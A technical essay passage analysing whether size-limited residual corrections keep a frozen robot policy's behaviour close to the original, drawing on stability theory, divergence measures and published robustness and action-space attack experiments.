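Without feedback, random corrections largely cancel, and the robot's distance from the path it would have taken under the frozen policy alone grows with the square root of time. A trained residual policy's corrections can add up instead. If the critic assigns a higher value to moving left at one step, it will often do so at the next step too, so the policy keeps pushing the robot left. Harmless exploration at the start of training is therefore little evidence of how far the trained policy will move the robot under the same limit.

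A single correction can also have a lasting effect. With $k = 0.2$, a 5 mm push shrinks to less than 1 mm within eight steps. With $k = 0$ it remains, and with $k = -0.1$ it grows to more than half a metre by step 50. A 5 mm correction can offset this 10% growth per step only while the gap is below 50 mm. Small adjustments can bring a straying robot back, as Yuan and colleagues argue, but in an unstable situation they have to come early.

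A real arm moves in many dimensions at once. For small disturbances, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use the general form

$$\delta x_{t+1} \approx (A_t + B_t K_t)\,\delta x_t + B_t\,\delta u_t.$$

Here $\delta x$ is the gap in state and $\delta u$ is the disturbance added to the command. The matrix $A_t$ describes how the next state depends on the current one, $B_t$ how it depends on the command, and $K_t$ how the policy's command depends on the state. In the example on the line, $A$ and $B$ are 1 and $K$ is $-k$. A robot may correct errors in height but amplify errors in rotation. Because the matrices change along the trajectory, it may also correct errors only until it picks up a long tool.

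Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to teach a policy to recover better from small displacements. During some demonstrations, they add random noise to the expert's movements but record the action the expert intended. With enough noise, this worked about as well in simulated locomotion as methods that repeatedly query the expert. Training on such demonstrations before adding a residual policy could reduce the gap that a given $\alpha$ allows.

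### Increments, targets, torques and chunks

The example on the line uses increments, but many robots take absolute position targets, for which the same $\alpha$ has a different meaning. If the base policy computes its target only from the position of an object, a 5 mm correction shifts the arm by 5 mm and does not affect the next target. This corresponds to $k = 1$, and the gap never exceeds 5 mm. But the policy usually also observes the arm's position, and it may have learned to set the target 10 mm ahead of the arm. Displacing the arm then displaces the next target too, and the gap accumulates as it does with increments. The value of $k$ therefore depends on how the policy computes its targets as well as on the command format.

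A third format adds each action to the previous target instead of to the arm's actual position. A correction of one degree per step can therefore move a joint's target by 30 degrees in 30 steps. If an object blocks a finger, the target keeps moving and the finger presses harder and harder. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) compares this format with absolute targets for dexterous manipulation. Learning with this format worked about as well as with absolute targets in one training set-up and much worse in another.

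How far a correction moves the robot also depends on the low-level controller. In *Residual Compliant Policy*, the correction shifts the target position, and an admittance controller, which lets the arm yield to contact forces, moves the arm toward that target. A shift that would move the tool in free space therefore mainly changes the contact force when the tool is pressing on a hard surface.

When actions are torques or forces, a steady correction produces acceleration. An extra newton accelerates a freely sliding 2 kg load by 0.5 m/s², so the load is 25 cm from where it would otherwise have been after one second and a metre away after two. Robot policies rarely output torques because doing so makes learning high-dimensional and inefficient, according to *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

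Feng and colleagues also analysed increments within action chunks. A step-wise increment starts from the previous position in the chunk, and a chunk-wise increment starts from the arm's position when the chunk began. If the prediction errors in a chunk of $\ell$ actions, taken together as one vector, have length at most $\delta$, the errors in the resulting positions can have length

$$\frac{2\ell+1}{\pi}\,\delta \ \text{ (approximately, step-wise)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ \text{ (chunk-wise or absolute)}.$$

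For a chunk of 30 actions, the factor is about 19. A correction behaves the same way. Adding 5 mm to each of 30 step-wise increments moves the final position by 150 mm, while the same correction to each chunk-wise increment moves it by 5 mm.

On a real arm, chunk-wise increments scored about 10% better than step-wise ones. They also beat absolute targets in all four combinations of network and coordinate system. With a flow-matching policy that controls the joints, for example, increments scored 88.0 overall and absolute targets scored 79.6. Designers therefore have good reasons to use increments, even though each new chunk starts from wherever the last one left the arm, so its displacement carries over.

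Chunks also delay the base policy's feedback. If the base policy with $k = 0.2$ plans eight actions at a time, a residual policy that acts at every step can add 40 mm before the base policy's next observation. If the next chunk then removes about 83% of the observed gap, as eight separate steps would, the gap at the end of a chunk can approach 48 mm instead of 25 mm.

The same delay is useful when the base policy's feedback does harm. Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if disturbances die out without the policy's help. A low-level controller that tracks position commands usually provides this stability. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, so the chunks need not be very long. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success on a difficult simulated task, hanging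 a tool on a frame. The result depends on the robot being stable under its low-level controller, so it would not help with a load that topples when left alone.

### When a small shift changes the outcome

All these calculations assume that the robot's next position changes smoothly with its present one, but contact breaks this assumption. If one peg is just above a hole and another is 1 mm to the side, above the rim, the same downward command pushes the first peg in and leaves the second outside. The distance between the pegs grows from 1 mm to the depth of the hole in a few steps, and a $k$ measured in free space can't be used to predict this growth.

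A small correction can have a large effect on a gripper if the controller opens it for any positive number and closes it for any negative one. Suppose the base policy outputs −0.03 while the robot carries a cup. A correction of 0.05 makes the number positive, so the gripper opens and the cup falls. When the base action is this close to zero, capping the correction at 0.05 is no safer than capping it at 1. An engineer could avoid the problem by leaving the gripper out of the correction, but then the correction couldn't directly fix a badly timed grasp.

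The base policy itself may contain such a threshold. If Behavior Transformer's cluster for passing an obstacle on the left scores 0.51 and its cluster for passing on the right scores 0.49, a slight change in the camera image can reverse the order and make the robot take the other route. A diffusion policy can also switch routes, even with identical input noise, because the amount of noise at which it switches may depend on the state.

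Large gaps between trajectories can also be harmless. A gripper that travels 50 mm higher over an empty table may put the cup in exactly the same place. The distance between two trajectories therefore does not determine whether their outcomes are close.

### What the theory of imitation implies

Simchowitz and colleagues state precisely when disturbances die out. In their definition, a system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs satisfy

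$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t \|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{j=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-j}\,\|u_j - u'_j\|,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the states and $u$ and $u'$ the inputs. The factor $\rho^{t-j}$ makes an old difference in input count for less and less. To apply this to a residual policy, treat the robot and its base policy as one system whose input is the correction. One run receives corrections, the other receives none, and both start in the same state. If there are $m$ action dimensions, a correction has length at most $\alpha\sqrt{m}$, so the gap is at most

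$$\frac{C\,\alpha\sqrt{m}}{1-\rho}.$$

The gripper on the line has $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $m = 1$, which gives the 25 mm again.

Their main theorem shows that a cloned policy may lack this stability even under excellent conditions. The robot is stable by itself and stable under the expert's control, and both the expert and the robot's dynamics are smooth and deterministic. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations, does not know the dynamics and cannot practise. It has to return a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For a certain family of such problems, some learner can make the error on the demonstrations as small as a quantity $\epsilon_n$, up to a constant, and $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. But for every learner of the permitted kind, some problem in the family makes the expected cost of execution at least proportional to

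$$\min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\ \text{a fixed ceiling}\},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the ceiling depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two robots, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other robot. The demonstrations look the same in both cases because they never show how the experts respond to an error in the one direction where they differ. Any smooth policy that fits the demonstrations will amplify errors on at least one of the robots, however it responds in that direction. In simulations of this problem, the policy performed worse when executed as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations, the usual measure of a cloned policy, fell.

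For a robot that may be unstable without the expert, the factor becomes $2^H$ for any method, again up to a ceiling, if the state has enough dimensions. The factor is only proportional to the task length when the expert keeps the robot stable and the demonstrations are varied enough.

These theorems concern imitators and do not imply that a deliberate correction must send the robot off course. A residual policy trains on the robot it will control, so it can learn which responses make errors grow and counteract them. A bad imitator can stray exponentially far from a stable expert because its error is small only near the demonstrations and may grow without bound elsewhere. A residual policy's corrections are limited in every state, so they cannot cause this when the base policy is stable.

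The doubt about the base policy still applies, because that policy was itself trained by imitation and may be unstable even when the robot and the original demonstrator were stable. A correction enters the system at the same place as an imitation error, and it may be worse because it can push steadily in one direction that the demonstrations never explored. Diffusion policies and chunked policies fall outside the main theorem's assumptions, but this does not prove that a particular one is stable.

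Some controllers do come with a proof. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a policy together with a certificate that nearby trajectories converge, and proves that the system remains incrementally stable under bounded disturbances. A limited correction could count as such a disturbance. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) works backwards from the permitted tracking error. If this error has to stay within a radius $R$, the disturbance $w$ that remains after the correction has to satisfy

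$$\gamma_0 \|w\| \le c_x R^2,$$

where $c_x$ describes how strongly the base controller reduces errors and $\gamma_0$ how strongly the disturbance feeds them. The method clips the correction accordingly, on the assumption that it may point in exactly the wrong direction. For the gripper on the line, the corresponding rule is $\alpha \le kR$, so staying within 10 mm with $k = 0.2$ requires a limit of 2 mm. Such a rule needs a reliable value for the base controller's stability, which an engineer can often derive for a hand-designed controller but usually not for a VLA.

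### From small actions to a bound on reward

A size limit also gives a bound on the change in expected return, though a weak one. The starting point is the performance difference lemma, the earlier identity for credit with the two policies exchanged:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} - J_{\text{base}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{corrected}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(Q_{\text{base}}(s_t, b_t + c_t) - Q_{\text{base}}(s_t, b_t)\big)\Big].$$

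$J$ is the expected discounted return, and $Q_{\text{base}}$ is the return that follows if the robot takes one action and then obeys the base policy alone. The average runs over the states that the corrected robot visits. Now suppose that $Q_{\text{base}}$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between two actions. Each term in the sum is then at most $L\alpha\sqrt{m}$, and the discount factors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

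$$|J_{\text{corrected}} - J_{\text{base}}| \le \frac{L\,\alpha\sqrt{m}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, seven action dimensions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right side is about 26. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, its return lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 26 is useless. The bound falls below 1 only if $\alpha$ is less than 0.004. At 20 mm per unit, that is 0.08 mm, which is too little for most useful corrections.

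The assumption about $L$ is also optimistic. If a change of 0.05 in one action decides whether a peg goes in, the value may jump from 0 to 1 over that distance, which makes $L$ at least 20. At a sharp gripper threshold there is no finite $L$ at all. Simchowitz and colleagues show that $L$ depends on stability too. If the robot with its policy is stable in their sense, and the policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of change in state, then

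$$L \le \frac{C\,(2 + L_\pi)}{1-\rho}.$$

The bound applies to costs that vary gradually with the state and action, such as distance from a path, but not to a reward that jumps at the moment of success. As $\rho$ approaches 1, disturbances last longer and the bound grows without limit.

Like the mathematics, the successes of residual learning suggest that small corrections can change outcomes substantially. With Behavior Transformer, a limit of only 0.03 was enough to bring cube stacking to near-perfect success. A limit that kept outcomes close to those of the base policy would have prevented this improvement. The limit applies equally to good and bad corrections, so a harmful correction of the same size may have as much influence.

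### Limits on probability instead of size

Reinforcement learning often keeps a new policy near an old one by limiting the change in probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the behaviour the new policy produces and averages the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It is measured in nats. The robot's physics are the same under both policies and cancel out of this ratio, so the divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step.

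Suppose the base policy draws each action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$ in each of seven dimensions. A residual policy adds 0.1 to all seven at every step. Over 200 steps, the divergence is

$$200 \times 7 \times \frac{0.1^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 700 \text{ nats}.$$

A correction within a size limit of 0.1 can therefore be very large by this measure. Total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability under the two policies, is also large. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is already about 0.81 for a single action. For the whole trajectory, it is so close to 1 that an observer who knew the base policy and recorded the actions could tell almost with certainty whether the correction was on.

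The robot can still behave well, and even follow a similar-looking path, with such a large divergence. If the base policy had a standard deviation of 0.01, the same correction would give 70,000 nats, although the robot would be no farther from its usual path on average. The divergence measures the correction relative to the base policy's randomness, while the size limit is in units of the action. For a deterministic base policy, any nonzero correction makes the divergence infinite and the total variation 1. Simchowitz and colleagues found a similar problem in imitation. A learner can approximate a continuous function more and more closely from examples and still almost never match it exactly, so a measure that counts every mismatch as a complete failure shows no improvement.

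A small KL divergence limits how much the probability of any event can change, a guarantee that a small correction alone does not provide. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, so if the divergence between whole trajectories is 0.02 nats, the probability of any event, such as dropping the cup, changes by at most 10 percentage points. This holds whatever happens at contacts, thresholds or forks in the route, and it does not require stability. But for the base policy with a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping the divergence that low over 200 steps would limit the constant shift to about 0.0005 per dimension, or 0.01 mm at 20 mm per unit.

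Limits on divergence and limits on the size of the correction also permit different changes. In the earlier example of the post, the base policy passed on the right in 5% of attempts. A policy that always passes on the right differs from it by $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, and moves the gripper 110 mm from its usual route. The constant shift of 0.1 in seven dimensions adds 3.5 nats of divergence at every step. A divergence limit therefore allows a rare behaviour to become common more readily than it allows a small, steady adjustment to a precise behaviour, while a size limit allows the small adjustment more readily.

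Wasserstein distance is more closely related to the size limit. It measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For the constant shift it is $0.1\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.26, however random the base policy is. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) bounds how much changing a frozen policy's actions can improve the return, using the Wasserstein distance from that policy. It also derives a version of the bound that uses KL divergence for normal distributions. Both versions start by comparing actions, so the difficulty of relating actions to outcomes remains.

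Another possibility is to compare how often two policies visit each state, called the occupancy measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests this against limits on action probabilities as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not want. Limits on occupancy are harder to implement because a program has to estimate occupancy from experience, whereas it can compute action probabilities directly. They can also block useful changes. In simple simulated worlds, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that in many cases no occupancy penalty would rank a truly better policy above both the original safe policy and one that exploited the reward.

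## What experiments show about departure, and limits other than size

Limiting the size of corrections can in theory still allow large departures from the base policy's trajectory, but departures in practice may be small. Yuan and colleagues argue that they are, calling it intuitive that limited corrections keep the trajectory close to the original. They also report that Policy Decorator preserves the base policy's smooth motion and its different ways of doing a task. Their experiments measured success rates but not the distance between corrected and uncorrected trajectories.

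### Smooth motion and several ways of doing a task

Policies trained purely by reinforcement learning often move jerkily, which makes them unsuitable for real hardware. The evidence that Policy Decorator avoids this is videos that show the corrected robot next to policies trained by reinforcement learning, including JSRL's. Videos can reveal an obvious difference in jerkiness, but testing whether the correction preserves the base policy's smoothness would require measuring the jerkiness of the robot with and without the correction.

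The size limit does not guarantee smooth motion either. From one step to the next, the command changes by

$$a_t - a_{t-1} = (b_t - b_{t-1}) + (c_t - c_{t-1}),$$

and the second bracket can be as large as $2\alpha$ in each dimension. At the limit of 0.03 for cube stacking, the correction can add a jump of at most 0.06. At the limit of 0.3 for peg insertion with Behavior Transformer, it can add 0.6 at every step, or 12 mm at 20 mm per unit. If the robot still moves smoothly on that task, the residual policy must have learned corrections that change slowly.

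For the different ways of doing a task, Yuan and colleagues offer an argument and a test. Suppose that the base policy's action comes with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An independent, normally distributed correction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ turns these into two distributions with

$$\text{means } m_1 + \mu \text{ and } m_2 + \mu, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_c^2}.$$

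The distance between the means stays the same, and two separate peaks remain as long as this distance is more than twice the new standard deviation. With means of −0.2 and 0.2, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\sigma_c = 0.06$, the new standard deviation is about 0.08. The means are 0.4 apart, well above the threshold of about 0.16, so both peaks remain.

This argument depends on Policy Decorator's residual policy receiving only the observation. Without the base action as input, it cannot respond differently to the two base actions. A residual policy that also receives the base action, as in ResiP, could add 0.1 to one and subtract 0.1 from the other, which would bring the peaks closer together.

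In the test, Yuan and colleagues drew 1,000 actions from each policy at a single state of the cube-stacking task, with Behavior Transformer as the base. The base actions formed two peaks, and the corrected actions kept both, with slight shifts in position and spread. This is unsurprising, because a correction limited to 0.03 could hardly have merged two clearly separate peaks. The test also gives little evidence about whole episodes. Even if both peaks remain at every state, corrections in the first 50 steps might bring the robot to a place from which the base policy almost always goes left. Counting how often the robot takes each route, with and without the correction, would show whether the correction changes the balance between routes.

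The plots by Xiao and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison of trajectories, and they suggest the opposite, since the corrected policies took quite different paths from the base VLA's. Their size limit was much looser than in most of the Policy Decorator experiments, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But the plots show that freezing the base policy and capping the correction are not enough to keep trajectories close.

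### Sending a robot to a different goal

Research on attacks provides a harsher test. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) froze a policy that drives a simulated robot to a goal, then trained a second policy to send the robot to a different goal. The second policy outputs a perturbation, and the robot executes the sum of this perturbation and the base action. This is the same architecture as a residual policy, with a different reward. The second policy is rewarded for bringing the robot closer to the wrong goal, gains a further 1 for reaching it, and loses 1 whenever the robot is at the original goal.

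The experiments used two robots, each with one action for driving and one for turning. The Point-Goal robot is simple to control, while the Car-Goal robot has two independently driven wheels and more complicated dynamics. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained five base policies from different random seeds and a second policy for each base policy. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and whenever the robot reached either goal, a new pair of goals appeared. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the robot reached each goal when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart, with the spread after the ± sign.

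| Task | Input of the second policy | Wrong goal | Original goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Base action and distance to the wrong goal | 11.1 ± 4.5 | 0.8 ± 1.1 |
| Point-Goal | The same, plus the base policy's observations | 6.2 ± 5.3 | 2.7 ± 2.9 |
| Car-Goal | Base action and distance to the wrong goal | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 4.7 ± 4.4 |
| Car-Goal | The same, plus the base policy's observations | 1.5 ± 1.9 | 3.6 ± 3.4 |

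In the best case, the robot almost never reached its original goal. It reached the wrong one 11 times per episode, about as often as vulnerable base policies reached their own goal without interference. Placing the goals at least 1.5 units apart made little difference on Point-Goal, where the robot reached the wrong goal 11.3 times per episode and the original goal 0.6 times.

Results varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. With only the base action and the distance as input, four of the five second policies for Point-Goal learned to collect high rewards. On Car-Goal, two made clear progress early in training, so the average combines base policies that were easy to redirect with others that hardly responded. The extra observations weakened the attack, perhaps because the base action already contains enough information and the rest acts as noise in training.

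Lee and colleagues expected the base policy to counteract perturbations. It still receives correct observations, so after each perturbation it chooses an action that suits the robot's new position, which may cancel some of the perturbation's effect. They argue for this correction but do not measure it. The correction corresponds to the feedback that keeps the gap small in the earlier gripper example.

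Another 15 pairs of policies were trained on Car-Goal to find out why some base policies were harder to redirect. The base policies that were hardest to redirect often output the largest or smallest possible action, 1 or −1. This is probably because a perturbation of −0.5 turns a gentle forward command of 0.2 into a backward one, but only halves a command of 1. Such on–off control wears out physical machines, so it is a poor way to make a robot safer.

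Training the base policy under attack also helped. For base policies that had been easy to redirect, average visits to the wrong goal fell from 10.8 to 6.0, and visits to the original goal rose from 1.0 to 5.7. Without an attack, the retrained policies did somewhat worse, reaching the original goal 9.4 times instead of 11.5. An engineer could train a base policy this way before freezing it, though the training did not work for every seed.

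The experiment shows that freezing the base policy does not preserve its goal, but it does not show that a correction as small as 0.1 could replace that goal with another. The actions range from −1 to 1, and Lee and colleagues state no limit on the perturbation. If the perturbation could be as large as the base action, the second policy could override the base policy and control the robot itself.

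### The same size limit with the opposite aim

An earlier paper by the same first author did set a perturbation budget. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) perturbed the engine commands of a simulated lunar lander by a total of up to 3, 4 or 5 over a window of 5 or 10 steps, which averages 0.3 to 1.0 per step. One attack divided the total evenly across the steps and was computed from the present step alone. The second simulated the steps ahead and could concentrate the perturbation where it would do the most damage. With the smallest budget, only the second attack lowered the lander's reward. In one episode under the second attack, the lander touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel.

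Even the smallest of these averages equals one of the larger limits in Policy Decorator, and the planned attack could concentrate its budget in a few steps. A limit of the same form as $\alpha$ appears in Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. They cap the perturbation in every action dimension at every step. To find the most damaging perturbations within the cap, they train a critic on

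$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{|\delta_i| \le \alpha} Q\big(s', \pi_{\text{base}}(s') + \delta\big)\Big].$$

This critic estimates the return if every later action also receives the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$. Replacing the minimum over $\delta$ with a maximum gives the value of the best possible residual policy for the same robot, base policy and set of permitted corrections.

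The table shows the average return of policies trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four simulated walking and running robots. The greedy attack chooses the perturbation that appears most harmful if no other perturbations follow it, and the planned attack uses the critic described above.

| Robot | Limit | No perturbation | Random | Greedy | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
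| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.2 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.2 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 1,110 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

The actions range from −1 to 1. Nie and colleagues list these limits for the tasks but don't state that the attacks used them, so the exact sizes are slightly uncertain. The difference between the columns is still large. Random perturbations reduced the ant's return by 2%, and planned ones reduced it by 87%. On the other three robots, planned perturbations reduced the return by between 70% and 81%.

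These are running robots, which can fall over after a badly timed push, so an arm on a table would probably lose less performance. The planned attack also used a critic trained for each base policy, and a fault in a real residual policy would rarely be so precisely targeted. But the experiment confirms that performance under random corrections does not reliably predict performance under directed corrections of the same size.

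### How much the reward restrains the correction

A defender of residual learning can reply that residual policies are normally rewarded for the task the base policy already attempts, so the two policies cooperate. In the attack on the navigation policies, the perturbation pushed towards a different goal from the base policy's, and the reward penalised the original goal.

The evidence supports this reply. At the same size limit, the simulated ant kept almost all of its return or lost most of it, depending on the aim of the perturbation. Policy Decorator's results also support it, since limits from 0.1 to 0.5 led to similar final success rates on chair pushing. If the limit were what kept the trained robot on task, making it five times looser should have mattered more. The limit protects early training, when the critic is unreliable, but once the residual policy has learned the task, the reward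 probably provides much of the restraint that people credit to $\alpha$.

A reward restrains only what it measures, however. Suppose that a robot earns 1 for putting a cup on a shelf. It earns the same whether it carries the cup over an empty table or over an open laptop. Discounting even favours some departures. With $\gamma = 0.97$, a success that comes 20 steps sooner is worth

$$0.97^{-20} \approx 1.84$$

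times as much, so the residual policy has a strong incentive to hurry, even if the demonstrators moved slowly for good reason. HIL-SERL's lid insertions, which always succeeded but sometimes broke the rule about inserting one edge first, are an example of what a success reward can miss.

The reward also has no effect after training ends. Saito and colleagues trained one version of VLaRL's residual policy with the right reward but without the mapper. On the real robot, the base policy sometimes succeeded at pushing a block on its own, but it never did with this residual added. A limit on the residual's size still holds when the inputs or the reward are wrong, which is when a safeguard is most useful, but it did not prevent this failure.

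To separate the effect of the size limit $\alpha$ from that of the reward, researchers could train residual policies with several values of $\alpha$ and several rewards. One reward might be for the ordinary task, one for something harmless and unrelated, such as keeping the gripper high, and one for a different goal. If the distance from the base policy's trajectories changed much more with the reward than with $\alpha$, the reward would be the stronger influence.

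### A gate on the direction of the correction

Several methods restrict something other than the size of the correction. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) addresses sudden changes in a robot's body or surroundings, such as a weakened motor or an added load. The base policy stays frozen while a residual learns from tracking errors during operation, without a reset. A component called the Stability Alignment Gate sets how much influence the correction has.

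The gate caps the correction's overall length and its size at each joint. It also compares the sign of the correction $c_j$ at each joint with the sign of the base action $b_j$ and weakens any part that opposes the base action:

$$\tilde c_j = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } b_j c_j \ge 0, \\ \kappa\, c_j & \text{if } b_j c_j < 0, \end{cases} \qquad 0 \le \kappa < 1.$$

With a base action of 0.30 and $\kappa$ = 0.2, the gate shrinks a correction of −0.10 to −0.02 but leaves a correction of +0.10 unchanged. It also raises the gain on the whole correction when the robot's performance falls below its normal level, and raises it further at joints with persistent errors.

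Jayasinghe and colleagues proved that the directional part never lengthens the correction and shrinks its opposing components by the factor $\kappa$. They note that this does not prove stability. The gate helps only if the base action still stabilises the robot after the change, which they assume from experience with learned walking policies.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, whose dynamics were changed 500 steps into each 5,000-step run. The table gives the final reward as a percentage of the reward before the change, and the number of steps the robot took to recover half of the lost reward. Each result is an average over 30 trials.

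| Change | Final reward, base alone | Final reward, with correction | Half recovery, base alone | Half recovery, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at 76% strength | 42.7% | 66.6% | 4,500 steps or more | 3,962 steps |
| 15% more mass | 100.1% | 104.4% | 1,950 steps | 168 steps |
| 2.1 times the friction | 93.3% | 96.5% | 4,500 steps or more | 189 steps |

The recovery times overstate the method's success with the extra mass, because the base policy alone already returned to full reward on that test. The weakened motors are the more serious problem. The correction greatly improved final reward there, although half recovery still took almost 4,000 steps. On two physical robots, an arm and a wheeled vehicle, the method cut recovery time by 19.5%. All these figures describe the whole method, including the learned correction, and they measure performance rather than departure from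 the base policy's behaviour.

The gate limits corrections that oppose the base action, but such corrections are sometimes needed. For example, ResiP's residual policy held back the base policy's premature push on the table leg, and a strict directional gate would have weakened that correction. Jayasinghe and colleagues keep some opposing correction for this reason, but someone has to choose how much.

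The sign test also depends on the format of the commands. The Go1's actions are normalised target positions for its joints. Suppose a joint is at 0.5 and the base policy sets a target of 0.3. A correction of +0.1 has the same sign as the target, so it passes the gate, although it slows the movement. With velocity commands, the sign would show the direction of movement.

The gain also rises whenever performance drops, whatever the cause, so if a bad correction makes the robot stumble, the gate gives that correction more influence. The caps limit this growth, but the method needs a performance signal that distinguishes a drop caused by a change in the robot from one caused by the correction itself.

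### Correcting only after a failure

*ReCoVLA* limits when a correction can act. A frozen VLA controls the robot by default, and a separate vision-language model looks for signs of failure in the five most recent images, taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognises a known kind of failure with enough confidence, it switches on a residual policy trained for that kind:

$$a_t = \Pi\big(b_t + \beta_t c_t\big), \qquad \beta_t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

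Here $\beta_t$ is the switch and $\Pi$ moves the sum to the nearest valid action. For an unknown failure, the switch stays off and the VLA runs alone.

A switch of this kind can guarantee something that a size limit cannot. Until it turns on, the robot's whole trajectory is the base policy's own, not just similar to it. In a run without any alarm, the behavioural departure is exactly zero. Once the correction is on, the only hard limit is the range of valid actions. The reward in training discourages large corrections and rapid changes by subtracting

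$$\lambda_1 \lVert c_t \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert c_t - c_{t-1} \rVert^2,$$

but the residual policy can accept this penalty if a large correction earns enough reward. The second term does address smoothness, which $\alpha$ leaves free.

The residual policies learned in simulation and then controlled a physical Fetch robot without further training. The tasks were tidying a toolbox, sorting vegetables and throwing away a soda can, with 20 trials of each. In simulation, the residual policies raised the average success rate of the base VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, from 36.7% to 66.7%. On the physical robot, the method reached 61.7%, 18.3 percentage points above the baselines.

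The reward design also contributed to this improvement. During training, the reward for each stage of a recovery counted only after the previous stage was complete, so the robot received no reward for moving towards the bin before it had grasped the can. Without this condition, the success rate in simulation was 48.3%. Isolating the effect of the switch would require a comparison with the same residual policies permanently switched on.

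Everything depends on recognising failures correctly. A missed failure leaves the robot no worse off than with the base policy alone, but a false alarm applies a strong correction to a run that was going well. Suppose that the model makes a new judgement every 15 seconds during a five-minute task and has a 2% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

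The long intervals also make the method unsuitable for preventing sudden accidents. The robot can pick up a can that has fallen next to the bin, but a dropped glass would break before the robot could respond.

### Checking consequences and plausibility

CereVLA limits corrections by their predicted consequences, which it checks before the robot executes them, rather than by their size. In principle, such a check could permit a large movement through empty space and reject a tiny one that would open the gripper. It needs accurate predictions for both the corrected action and the base action. A prediction that covers only the next moment would miss a collision that a 5 mm shift causes 40 steps later.

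A critic estimates effects further ahead, and FIND uses its critics for this kind of check. But the differences between the values a critic compares can be small. In DAWN's peg task, they were only a few per cent of the values, so errors of that size could reverse the ranking. The check is also less independent if the same critic trained the residual policy, because that policy has already learned from the critic's errors. A separately trained model, or a simple physical rule about forces and forbidden areas, would be a better safeguard.

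Another limit keeps the corrected action within the base policy's support, the set of actions that the base policy might plausibly choose. In the example of the gripper and the post, the base policy usually outputs −0.5 and occasionally 0.6. A support limit would permit a change of 1.1, from −0.5 to 0.6, but might reject a change of 0.1, from −0.5 to −0.4, because the base policy never outputs −0.4. The limit therefore protects against unfamiliar commands, but the residual policy can still choose any familiar action every time, including a rare one that may be a mistake.

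Estimating the support of a diffusion policy takes many samples. If the base policy passes on the right 5% of the time, there is an 18% chance that none of 33 samples will do so, and the program would then wrongly reject passing on the right. The limit also prevents improvement in states where the base policy is consistently wrong, as it seems to have been at the critical state that Kowshik and colleagues examined.

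### How to measure departure

The most direct way to measure departure is to run the robot with and without the correction from the same starting points. In a simulator, both runs can also use the same random numbers, including a diffusion policy's input noise, so any difference between them comes from the correction. On a physical robot, even two runs of the base policy alone differ, so experimenters have to measure that difference for comparison.

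One suitable statistic is the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent runs of the base policy, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent runs with the correction, and $d$ is the distance between two trajectories, it is

$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(X,X')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y')].$$

With an ordinary straight-line distance for $d$, $D$ is zero only if the two kinds of run have the same distribution. Suppose that base runs are on average 28 mm apart, corrected runs 10 mm apart, and a base run and a corrected run 30 mm apart. Then $D$ is $2 \times 30 - 28 - 10 = 22$ mm, because the corrected robot has lost most of the base policy's variety. Comparing only the 30 mm with the 28 mm would miss this change. Measuring $D$ over whole episodes would test the claim that the correction preserves the base policy's ways of doing a task.

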